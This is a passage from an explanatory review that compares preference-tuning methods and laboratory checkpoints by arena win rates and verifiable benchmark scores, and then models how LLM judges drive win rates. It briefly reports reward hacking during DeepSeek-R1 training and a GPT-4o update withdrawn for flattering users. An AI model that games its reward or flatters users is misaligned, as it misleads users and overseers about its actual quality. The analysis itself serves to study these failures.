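| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 |

In three comparisons, DPO raised the Arena-Hard score by 8.1, 22.8 and 4.6 points and lowered the world-knowledge score by 1.0, 1.8 and 1.8 points, respectively. Each world-knowledge score has a margin of error of 0.5 points, so the losses are small but probably real. The instruction-following scores have margins of about 3.5 points, which are too wide to show whether those scores changed.

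The size of the win-rate gain did not predict the size of the knowledge loss. The Magpie model gained five times as much on Arena-Hard as the UltraChat model but lost the same amount of knowledge. The models also ranked differently on the two measures before DPO, when the Tulu model had the most world knowledge and the lowest Arena-Hard score.

The "world knowledge" category also includes mathematics, coding and reasoning. But its average appears to weight each test by its number of questions. If so, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, make up about 83% of the average, and a large change in mathematics or coding would hardly affect it.

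Feuer and colleagues also compared five tuning methods on the UltraChat model. All five raised its Arena-Hard score above both of the pre-tuning scores the paper reports (9.2 and 4.4), but only ORPO raised world knowledge, by 0.4 points. Among the five, higher Arena-Hard scores went with lower world knowledge (a correlation of −0.69) and lower instruction following (−0.94). With only five methods, the correlation with world knowledge could easily be chance, while the one with instruction following just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The pattern resembles the one in the SimPO data, but it may not be independent evidence, because Feuer and colleagues used publicly released checkpoints where they could, and some of these may also be in the SimPO data.

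The tests in these experiments were on small models. To see whether leading models showed a similar split, Feuer and colleagues correlated the scores of eight top models on two human or LLM-judged rankings and two suites with reference answers, HELM and LiveBench:

| Pair | Correlation across eight models |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
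| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Benchmarks of the same kind agreed closely, and benchmarks of different kinds agreed less. Eight models are too few to conclude much more. The confidence interval around the correlation of 0.68 runs from about −0.05 to 0.94, and choosing only top models tends to weaken correlations because their scores are close together. The correlations are also between models' scores, not between gains in those scores.

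### Reasoning models that kept their mathematics

The results were quite different for models that reason at length before answering. In *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied preference tuning to three small DeepSeek reasoning models that had been trained on worked solutions but not on preferences. The training prompts, taken from UltraFeedback, were ordinary conversation, not mathematics. Each model wrote five responses to every prompt. A reward model ranked them by their final answers, with the reasoning left out, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

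Standard DPO is awkward for such models. The preference concerns only the final answer $y$, but the model first writes a reasoning trace $r$, and many traces could lead to the same answer. Ideally, DPO would use the total probability of the answer over all of them:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_r \pi(r, y \mid x)$$

There are far too many traces to add up, so developers use the one trace that the model happened to write. Traces are long and vary a lot, which makes each training update noisy. The method that Zhu and colleagues propose, BVPO, computes a second update in which the model answers with no reasoning, and mixes the two:

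$$g = \alpha\, g_{\text{trace}} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{\text{empty}}$$

The second update contains no noise from the choice of trace, so mixing multiplies the variance from that source by $\alpha^2$. With equal weights, that variance falls to a quarter of its original value. Mixing also introduces some bias, because the second update does not use the reasoning.

They compared BVPO with SimPO and DPO. The table gives the change in Arena-Hard win rate, followed by the change in average score on six mathematics tests, all with reasoning on:

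| Starting model | SimPO | DPO | BVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | +2.7, −0.1 | +2.8, +0.5 | +7.9, +1.8 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | +1.1, +1.2 | +0.7, +3.1 | +4.3, +4.0 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +3.8, +0.5 | +3.3, +0.5 | +6.1, +1.4 |

The win rate rose in all nine runs and the mathematics average in eight. In every lineage, the method with the largest win-rate gain also had the largest gain in mathematics. The correlation between checkpoints' two scores, each measured relative to the lineage's average, is 0.78, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.97. The same calculation gave −0.53 for SimPO's 36 checkpoints.

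Many of the mathematics gains are too small to mean much on their own. Two of the six tests are 30-question AIME exams, whose scores are noisy even though Zhu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts per question. A half-point rise in the average could easily be noise, though BVPO's 4.0-point gain on the smallest model probably isn't. At the least, these models were better liked after training on data that had little to do with mathematics, and their mathematics scores did not visibly fall.

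The result depends on the reasoning mode. With reasoning off, SimPO and DPO lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard win rate by 3.1 and 3.6 points, although the same checkpoints' win rates rose with reasoning on. Their AlpacaEval 2 win rates rose in both modes. A developer who measured Arena-Hard without reasoning and mathematics with it would have reported the opposite of the usual divergence.

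### A better average with worse arithmetic

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, present their results as evidence that preference tuning needn't damage other abilities. They propose HyPO, a small change to DPO. Ordinary DPO compares the tuned model's margin in favour of the preferred answer with the starting model's:

$$\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$$

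If the starting model ranks the rejected answer higher, its margin $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is negative. DPO then gives the pair less weight once the tuned model's margin is above $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, even if the tuned model still ranks the rejected answer higher. HyPO replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero in these cases. For example, if the starting model's margin is −3, the tuned model's is −1 and $\beta$ is 1, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12 in the next update and HyPO gives it 0.73.

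The main comparison used the same four types of starting model as the SimPO experiments. On all four, HyPO had higher AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard win rates than DPO and SimPO, and its average over six tests with known answers was 1.2 to 3.9 points higher than the starting model's. Yuan and colleagues conclude that HyPO maintains or improves performance on these tests relative to the baselines.

GSM8K doesn't fit that summary. HyPO's score was below the starting model's in all four lineages:

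| Starting model | Before tuning | DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 34.6 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 44.1 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3-Base | 50.3 | 54.7 | 50.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 74.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 70.3 |

Large gains elsewhere, especially on TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions), hid these losses in the average. Within lineages, methods with higher length-controlled win rates again tended to have lower GSM8K scores (correlation −0.66, interval −0.92 to 0.01). The slope is much gentler than in the SimPO data, with about 0.3 points of GSM8K lost per extra point of win rate instead of about 1.

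These figures also help us judge whether the large GSM8K losses in the SimPO data came from the test set-up. In that data, Llama-3-Instruct lost 18 points after SimPO training and Llama-3-Base lost almost 15, whereas the changes here are −3.5 and +0.1. Yuan and colleagues used some of the released SimPO checkpoints but don't specify which. If they used these two, the same weights showed no such large losses in a different test set-up. Either way, two later teams have now found no losses that large, so it seems unwise to treat the original ones as typical.

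### How often the signs agreed

The next table counts the checkpoint-and-test pairs in which the preference measure and the verifiable score changed in the same direction. An unchanged score counts as a disagreement. The counts for the four HyPO starting models rely on the assumption that every win rate rose, because Yuan and colleagues don't give win rates before tuning. This is fairly safe, since all 36 checkpoints in the SimPO experiments started from the same kinds of model and improved on AlpacaEval 2.

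| Starting model | Mathematics | Academic knowledge | Code | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA base model, RSI Arena | 6 of 20 | 12 of 30 | 12 of 20 | – |
| Three SFT models, SOS-Bench | – | 1 of 7 | – | – |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 14 of 18 | – | – | – |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 18 of 18 | – | – | – |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 11 of 18 | – | – | – |
| Mistral-Base | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | – | 2 of 3 |
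| Llama-3-Base | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

If tuning had no effect on a verifiable score, random error would still move the score in the same direction as the win rate about half the time. The RSI Arena row is close to that, with 30 of the 64 scores that changed moving in the same direction as the human rating.

Some of the other rows are above half and others are below. TruthfulQA rose with the win rate for 11 of 12 checkpoints and for 33 of 36 in the SimPO data, the most consistent agreement so far. MMLU, which supplies the knowledge counts in the last four rows, usually fell, but never by more than 1.6 points. ARC-Challenge, which the table leaves out, rose for all 12 of the same checkpoints, so even two tests of factual knowledge can move in opposite directions.

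In mathematics, the reasoning models' scores rose in 43 of 54 cases, while GSM8K scores rose for only 3 of the 12 checkpoints in the last four rows. The reasoning models learned from their own answers, whereas at least the Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Base models learned from other models' answers. The two groups also had different tests and scoring programs, so these results don't establish that preference tuning is safe for reasoning models and harmful for others. A fairer comparison would use the same preference dataset and mathematics tests for both kinds of model.

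As in the SimPO data, the counts within a row aren't independent. The table also covers only a few papers, and most of them propose a new tuning method, which gives researchers a reason to look for settings where it does well.

Other papers are hard to include because they combine the verifiable scores. For example, *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reports separate win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard but only an average for a suite that includes GSM8K and MMLU. Such an average would have agreed with HyPO's win rate in all four cases, even though HyPO's GSM8K score fell each time.

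## What laboratories' own checkpoints and product updates show

The experiments so far mostly used small models. Laboratories that build larger open-weight models sometimes publish a model's scores after each stage of training, which show how win rates and verifiable scores changed during real development. These scores are harder to interpret than experimental results because a single stage often rewards both well-liked answers and correct ones.

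### Qwen3-32B

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for Qwen3-32B after three successive stages. For the scores in the table, the model reasoned before answering. IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU.

| Test | After reasoning RL | After SFT | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
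| LiveBench | 68.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

The first of these stages rewarded the model for correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. The SFT stage taught it to answer either with or without reasoning first. Only general RL used human preferences.

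Over the last two stages, Arena-Hard rose by 7 points while AIME fell by 2.4 and LiveCodeBench by 2.7. That looks like a divergence caused by preference tuning, but 1.9 points of the AIME loss came during SFT. The other half point could easily be noise. Even with 64 answers to each question, random variation in the answers alone gives the difference between two checkpoints a standard error of up to

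$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.82 \times 0.18}{30 \times 64}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 points. The LiveCodeBench loss was split more evenly, with 1.2 points lost in SFT and 1.5 in general RL.

Even those 1.5 points may have little to do with preferences. General RL covered more than 20 kinds of task, including tool use, and used three sources of reward. Fixed rules checked whether answers followed instructions and formats, another Qwen model compared some answers with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored answers that had no reference. The published scores don't separate the effects of these rewards. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems, and says it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

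The same general RL stage had a different effect when the model answered without reasoning. Arena-Hard rose from 88.5 to 92.8, much as before, but this time AIME also rose, from 28.5 to 31.0, as did GPQA Diamond, from 50.4 to 54.6. LiveCodeBench hardly changed. The weights are the same in both cases, so whether the stage helped or hurt the model's mathematics depends on whether it reasons before answering. One possible reason is that general RL encouraged the model to show more working in its answers, which would help most when it hadn't already reasoned.

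### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe four stages. They fine-tuned a base model on a few thousand readable worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning with rewards mainly for correct answers. Next they went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, many of them written by the earlier checkpoint. A second round of reinforcement learning then produced the released model. Because of the restart, only the two reinforcement learning stages compare a checkpoint with its direct successor:

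| Test | First RL stage | Second RL stage |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 → 63.5 | 64.6 → 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.1 → 70.7 | 71.2 → 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8 → 28.2 | 24.9 → 30.1 |

The first RL stage raised the AIME score by 15 points, and scores rose on 17 of the 18 tests with known answers. The model's preference win rate fell by 3.8 points on Arena-Hard but rose by 5.7 on AlpacaEval 2, even though the same version of GPT-4 Turbo judged both.

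The second stage raised both preference scores a lot, and 15 of the 18 verifiable scores also rose, mostly by a little. However, the stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the preference rewards applied only to the last 400. It also included mathematics and coding problems with rule-based rewards, which could have offset any harm from the preference rewards. The preference gains may also be somewhat specific to these benchmarks, because the helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had judged using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

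Guo and colleagues kept the preference phase short because they found that longer training against the preference reward could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model scores highly without giving the answers people want. Their plot of one such run shows the reward rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. The released model therefore comes from a point in training that its developers chose partly to avoid this divergence between reward and performance.

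DeepSeek also trained a separate model, R1-Zero, from the same base, using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended. R1-Zero scored 53.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 92.3 for R1, but it did better on GPQA Diamond (75.8 against 71.5) and on a 2024 Chinese mathematics competition (88.1 against 78.8). Presentation probably explains much of the gap in preference. The judge saw only the text after the reasoning, where R1-Zero gave just a final answer. It did not see the reasoning itself, in which R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese.

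Making a model's output more readable can slightly reduce its performance. When Guo and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for reasoning in a single language, its mathematics performance stayed about the same and its coding got slightly worse.

### Tülu 3

Tülu 3 has a separate DPO stage, so it shows the effect of preference tuning more clearly. Lambert and colleagues report these scores before and after DPO. MATH consists of competition problems and is harder than GSM8K.

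| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 | 30.4 → 49.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 | 91.1 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 | 63.4 → 59.9 |
| HumanEval (pass@10) | 86.2 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 |
| MMLU | 65.9 → 68.7 | 78.9 → 83.3 | 84.4 → 86.6 |
| PopQA | 29.3 → 29.3 | 48.6 → 46.3 | 55.7 → 55.4 |

Lambert and colleagues report that GSM8K scores rose at all three model sizes, whereas they fell for 29 of the 36 checkpoints in the SimPO data. Across all the verifiable tests Lambert and colleagues report for their models, 19 of 28 scores rose along with the win rate.

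The size of the win-rate gain is a poor guide to the gain in mathematics. The three models gained 21, 23 and 19 points on AlpacaEval 2, while their MATH scores changed by +10.5, +8.6 and −3.5. The HumanEval scores allow ten attempts per problem, so the 8B model's score might have fallen because its attempts had become more alike, even if a typical attempt was as good as before.

The preference data may help explain the gains in mathematics. About 35,000 of the 425,000 prompts that Lambert and colleagues assembled for DPO came from mathematics datasets, and another 14,000 were about code. The final training stage, which used verifiable rewards, raised MATH scores at every model size, including by 7.4 points for the 405B model, and raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by less than 2 points.

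### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, which also made Tülu 3, published scores after each training stage for its next family of models in *Olmo 3* (2025). The Think models reason before answering and the Instruct models don't. Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning that mixed verifiable rewards with an LLM judge's scores for ordinary conversation. The institute later extended the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, and the table lists the result as "longer RL".

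| Test | Think 32B: SFT → DPO → RL → longer RL | Instruct 32B: SFT → DPO → RL |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 → 69.1 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 → 78.1 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 → 83.3 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |
| GPQA | 55.7 → 57.6 → 58.1 → 56.7 | 41.3 → 47.9 → 48.6 |
| IFBench | 37.0 → 34.4 → 47.6 → 68.1 | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 |
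| PopQA | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 → 30.9 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 |

DPO raised the win rate and the mathematics and coding scores together. It did the same for the 7B Think model, whose AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 43.9% to 50.6% and whose AIME 2025 score rose from 57.6% to 62.7%. However, that model's score on the easier MATH test fell by 2 points.

AlpacaEval 2 win rates then stopped tracking scores on verifiable tasks during reinforcement learning in both 32B models. The Instruct model's AIME score more than doubled while its win rate fell by 10 points. After DPO and 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning, the Think model had the same win rate as after SFT, 69.1%, but its AIME score was 12 points higher and its IFBench score was 31 points higher. Noise is unlikely to explain these results, since repeated AlpacaEval 2 runs of the same model had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

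The institute intended the LLM judge's rewards to prevent this kind of loss. When it trained a 7B model only on following precise instructions, AlpacaEval 2 scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Mixing in other tasks, including judged conversation, kept the AlpacaEval 2 scores up. The released 7B Think model's win rate rose slightly during reinforcement learning, from 50.6% to 52.1%, but the same mix evidently didn't prevent the loss in the 32B Think model.

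PopQA followed the win rate in both 32B models, rising with DPO and falling with reinforcement learning, even as AIME kept rising.

The joint gains from DPO are less surprising given how the institute made its preference pairs. For the Think models, nobody compared the two answers in a pair. The preferred answer always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model. On ten verifiable tests, the larger model averages 83.2 and the smaller one 35.1, so the preferred answers must usually have been more accurate as well as better written. (The Instruct model's data also included pairs chosen by an LLM judge.)

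The contrast between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair seems to matter. Fine-tuning a 7B checkpoint to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average on the ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO, which also used the rejected answers, raised it to 72.9.

### Other DPO checkpoints, and the ones nobody released

*What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) contains mathematics scores for two more public DPO checkpoints, on samples of 150 to 200 problems. OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, improved from 61% to 74% on GSM8K and from 16% to 31% on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Zephyr, a chat model from 2023, stayed at 37% on GSM8K and fell from 7% to 4% on MATH-500, a difference of about six problems.

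The paper also tests the effect of exaggerating each update by moving the weights one and a half times as far from the starting checkpoint. OLMo 2's GSM8K score stayed at 74%, but Zephyr's fell 14 points to 23%. The damage evidently depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance.

Laboratories' tables are subject to selection bias, which a planned experiment can avoid. The Olmo 3 developers tried various learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO, then chose the best candidates using tests that included both AlpacaEval 2 and mathematics. Lambert and colleagues chose their preference data in a similar way. A DPO run that raised the win rate but sharply lowered mathematics scores would probably not have appeared in either table.

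The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 results are therefore good evidence that preference tuning can improve both win rates and verifiable scores when developers track both, but weak evidence about what a win-rate gain implies when nobody has checked the verifiable scores.

### GPT-4o in November 2024

Outsiders can only compare the old and new versions of a product, because updates don't come with tables of results for each training stage. They made this comparison when OpenAI updated GPT-4o on November 20, 2024, advertising more natural and engaging writing.

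According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot in Chatbot Arena* (2024), the updated model collected more than 8,000 votes under the name "anonymous-chatbot" in the week before its release. It rose from second place to first overall, both with and without style control, from second to first in coding, and from fourth to third in mathematics. Its creative writing rating rose from 1365 to 1402, which implies an expected win rate of 55% against its predecessor.

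The next day, the testing company Artificial Analysis announced that the new version scored well below the August one. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* (2024) reports that the model's score on the company's overall quality index fell from 77 to 71, the same score as GPT-4o mini, a much smaller model.

Coagulopath's critical blog post *The Fate of GPT-4o* collects several scores that other testers published for the new version, along with OpenAI's own. The research group Epoch AI has a page for each version, *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* and *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)*.

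| Tester | Test | Earlier version | November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | GPQA Diamond | 51% | 39% |
| Artificial Analysis | MATH | 78% | 69% |
| OpenAI | GPQA | 53.1% | 46.0% |
| OpenAI | MMLU | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| Epoch AI | GPQA Diamond | 49% | 48% |
| Epoch AI | MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems) | 53% | 50% |
| LiveBench | Overall | 56.0 | 52.8 |
| Aider | Code editing | 71.4% | 71.4% |

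The earlier version is the August one except perhaps in OpenAI's two rows, where Coagulopath doesn't say which version each figure belongs to.

Seven of the eight scores fell and none rose, so the direction of the change is fairly clear, but its size is much less certain. On GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis measured a drop of 12 points, while Epoch AI measured a drop of one point. Their scores for the August version were close, but their scores for the November version differed by 9 points.

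Chance could account for some of the difference. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so if each tester asked every question once, each measured loss could have a standard error of up to 5 points. But Artificial Analysis wrote that it was "consistently" measuring lower scores, which makes a single unlucky run less likely. A new answer format could also have produced the difference, if one scoring program handled it better than the other.

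The November version scored slightly higher than the August one on Epoch AI's composite index of many benchmarks, at 129 against 127. But the two versions weren't tested on all the same benchmarks. For example, only the November page has results for ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles), and only the August page has a result for MMLU. The November version also scored slightly lower on both GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, so the two-point rise is weak evidence that the model had improved.

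The new version rose in Arena's mathematics category while its MATH score fell. The two can move in opposite directions because Arena's mathematics rating measures voters' preferences between answers to whatever mathematics questions they ask. If both versions can answer most of those questions correctly, voters will prefer the clearer explanation.

Neowin doesn't name the version of GPT-4o that had been in second place. OpenAI had also updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o in September, so the arena ranks may compare the November version with September's, while Artificial Analysis compared it with August's. The November version scored lower on LiveBench than both earlier versions, since Coagulopath gives the September version 54.3.

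Coagulopath notes that GPT-4o's arena rating rose from 1285 for the first version to 1360 for the November one. Coagulopath equates this with a 70% win rate against the first version, but a 75-point gap corresponds to 61%, and attributes the rise to aggressive tuning for human preference without any real advance in ability. Controlling for style lowered the November version's rating by about 50 points, which partly fits that explanation, though the model stayed in first place.

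### What a product update can prove

OpenAI didn't disclose how it trained the November version, which may have scored lower simply because it was a smaller model. Artificial Analysis measured the new version's output at about 180 tokens per second, up from 80. OpenAI's models often run faster on launch day, before many customers have switched to them, but Artificial Analysis hadn't seen the speed double before and concluded that the new version was probably smaller.

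If so, the two versions don't belong to one lineage. The smaller size could have lowered the test scores while separate tuning raised the votes, so the case wouldn't show whether preference tuning harms accuracy. The cause hardly matters to a customer, because the product got worse on most of the available tests while climbing to the top of the arena. Digital Trends quotes Artificial Analysis's advice that developers test carefully before switching from the August version.

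Even a well-documented case can't show how often a model gains votes while its exam scores fall. Reporters covered the GPT-4o scores because the fall was surprising. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for flattering users and the special version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in the arena also became known because something had gone wrong. An update that improves both votes and exam scores attracts much less attention.

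To estimate the frequency, someone would have to choose the updates before seeing their results, for instance by taking every dated release from several companies over one year. They would then need each old and new version's arena rating and scores on tasks with verifiable answers, measured under the same settings.

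## When the judge causes the divergence

GPT-4o's November update gained votes while most of its test scores fell. Voters may have mistaken wrong answers for right ones, but a win rate can rise while accuracy falls even if the judge never prefers a wrong answer to a right one.

### Where a win rate comes from

Suppose a judge compares the tuned checkpoint's answers directly with the SFT checkpoint's. The two answers are both right or both wrong on a share $c$ of the prompts. Only the tuned checkpoint is right on a share $g$, and only the SFT checkpoint is right on a share $l$, so tuning changes accuracy by $g - l$.

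When the answers are equally correct, the judge has to decide on something else, such as clarity, length, tone or layout. Call all of this style, and let $s$ be the share of these prompts that the tuned checkpoint wins. When only one answer is right, let $q$ be how often the judge prefers it. The win rate is then

$$W = c\,s + g\,q + l\,(1-q)$$

Say 88% of prompts have equally correct answers, 4% are newly right and 8% are newly wrong, so accuracy falls by 4 points. The tuned checkpoint wins 60% of the equal prompts on style, and the judge picks the right answer 75% of the time when there is only one:

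$$W = 0.88 \times 0.6 + 0.04 \times 0.75 + 0.08 \times 0.25 = 0.578$$

The win rate is 57.8%. With a perfect judge ($q = 1$) it is still 56.8%.

To see why a perfect judge makes so little difference, subtract one half from both sides and use the fact that the three shares add up to 1:

$$W - \tfrac{1}{2} = c\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + (g - l)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The second term is at most half the change in accuracy. In the example, style adds 8.8 points to the win rate, and the lost accuracy subtracts 2 points with a perfect judge or 1 point with the imperfect one. With a perfect judge, the tuned checkpoint needs to win only 52.3% of the equal prompts to keep its win rate above 50%.

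If style made no difference, a perfect judge would give this checkpoint a win rate of 48%. With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a developer could easily miss the loss.

The same formula helps explain why levels can correlate when gains don't. Unrelated models may differ widely in correctness. If one is right where the other is wrong on 50% of prompts and the reverse happens on 2%, the stronger model wins 57.2% of comparisons with the same imperfect judge, even if it loses on style 60% of the time. Two checkpoints from one lineage rarely differ that much in correctness, so style usually determines the winner.

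Prompts with no right answer, such as a request for a poem, also belong in $c$, which makes $c$ larger still on a site like Arena. A preference on equal prompts can be reasonable, because the clearer of two correct answers is more useful. Style control adjusts only $s$, so a developer can't learn from it what happened to $g$ and $l$.

The formula simplifies by using the same $q$ for newly right and newly wrong prompts. A judge that likes the tuned checkpoint's style will probably pick the right answer more often when the tuned checkpoint wrote it. If the judge picks the right answer on 85% of newly right prompts and 65% of newly wrong ones, the win rate in the example rises to 59.0%.

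### A wrong fact and a sarcastic tone

Real judges do make mistakes, and Feuer and colleagues tested which flaws in an answer lead judges to mark it down. They altered the Arena-Hard answers of their best model, the Magpie model after DPO, in several ways. For one version, they changed one important fact in every answer, for example by turning a condition that always held into one that never did. For the other versions, they told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers without changing the factual claims.

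| Change to every answer | Share of the Arena-Hard score lost |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The edits changed the answers to different degrees, since a wrong fact leaves the rest of a long answer intact while sarcasm affects every sentence. Most users would dislike a sarcastic assistant too. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also weaker than the benchmark's usual judge. Still, a model that put a serious error in every answer would keep 87% of its score, more than it would keep if its answers were brief.

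In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues asked four judges, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for an overall preference and for separate preferences on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across models, style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with overall scores, compared with 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness.

The judge gave all these ratings in response to one set of instructions, so it may have rated an answer as well written because it already preferred it. The 0.999 therefore doesn't prove that judges care only about style. The "correctness" rating is also only the judge's assessment, and it would be high for a confident wrong answer that the judge mistook for a correct one. Even the 0.881 may therefore overstate how closely the verdicts follow the truth.

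### How often judges pick the right answer

Estimating $q$ requires pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built 350 such pairs by having GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. They excluded answers that a scoring program had marked wrong only because of their format. Because the same model wrote both answers, their styles are similar, much as they would be for two checkpoints from the same lineage.

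All the judges in the table used Arena-Hard's instructions. The figures are the percentage of pairs judged correctly:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.1 | 43.9 | 69.6 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

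These figures understate $q$. Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted a verdict that flipped as an error, whereas it would count as half a win in a win rate. A judge that guessed at random each time would score about 25% on their measure rather than 50%. GPT-4o's $q$ would be between 56.6%, if none of its errors were flips, and 78.3%, if all of them were. For o3-mini the range is 80.9% to 90.4%.

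Judges that reason at length do much better, at least on problems that can be worked out. o3-mini got all 42 coding pairs right but missed nearly a third of the knowledge pairs, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a missing fact. Newer judges are probably more accurate than these.

A judge also has trouble recognizing its own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs GPT-4o wrote but only 44.8% on pairs it wrote itself. A developer who uses the same model as the judge and as the starting point for tuning should therefore expect a low $q$.

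*CodeJudgeBench* (2026) compared 26 judges on code and found that small reasoning models could beat much larger models that don't reason. All the judges were sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, such as variable names and misleading comments. In *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judgments of AI agents' tool use, every judge, whatever its size, levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy on hard requests when it had no reference answer.

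*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges, many of them small. The judges averaged 54.5% on JudgeBench's pairs after combining both answer orders. On LLMBar's adversarial set, where the worse answer is designed to look better, they averaged 45.6%, and 72% of them did worse than chance. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on that set.

Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a small classifier on each judge's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing a verdict. It picked the better answer on the adversarial set 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and other surface features. So these judges' activations contained some of the information needed to choose correctly, but their verdicts didn't reflect it. On JudgeBench the same technique reached only 54.8%, hardly better than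 the verdicts, so the judges there mostly seem to have lacked that information.

Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that leading judges from different companies tend to make the same errors, with an average correlation of 0.42. Under the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, six such judges are worth

$$\frac{6}{1 + 5 \times 0.42} \approx 1.9$$

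independent ones. Adding five open-weight judges raised the paper's own estimate from 1.9 to 3.8, since their errors were less like those of the leading models.

A more accurate judge would do little to reduce the divergence in the worked example. Raising $q$ from 60% to 90% lowers the tuned checkpoint's win rate by only 1.2 points, from 58.4% to 57.2%. The checkpoint still wins because the better judge still prefers its style on the other 88% of prompts.

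### Giving the judge the answer

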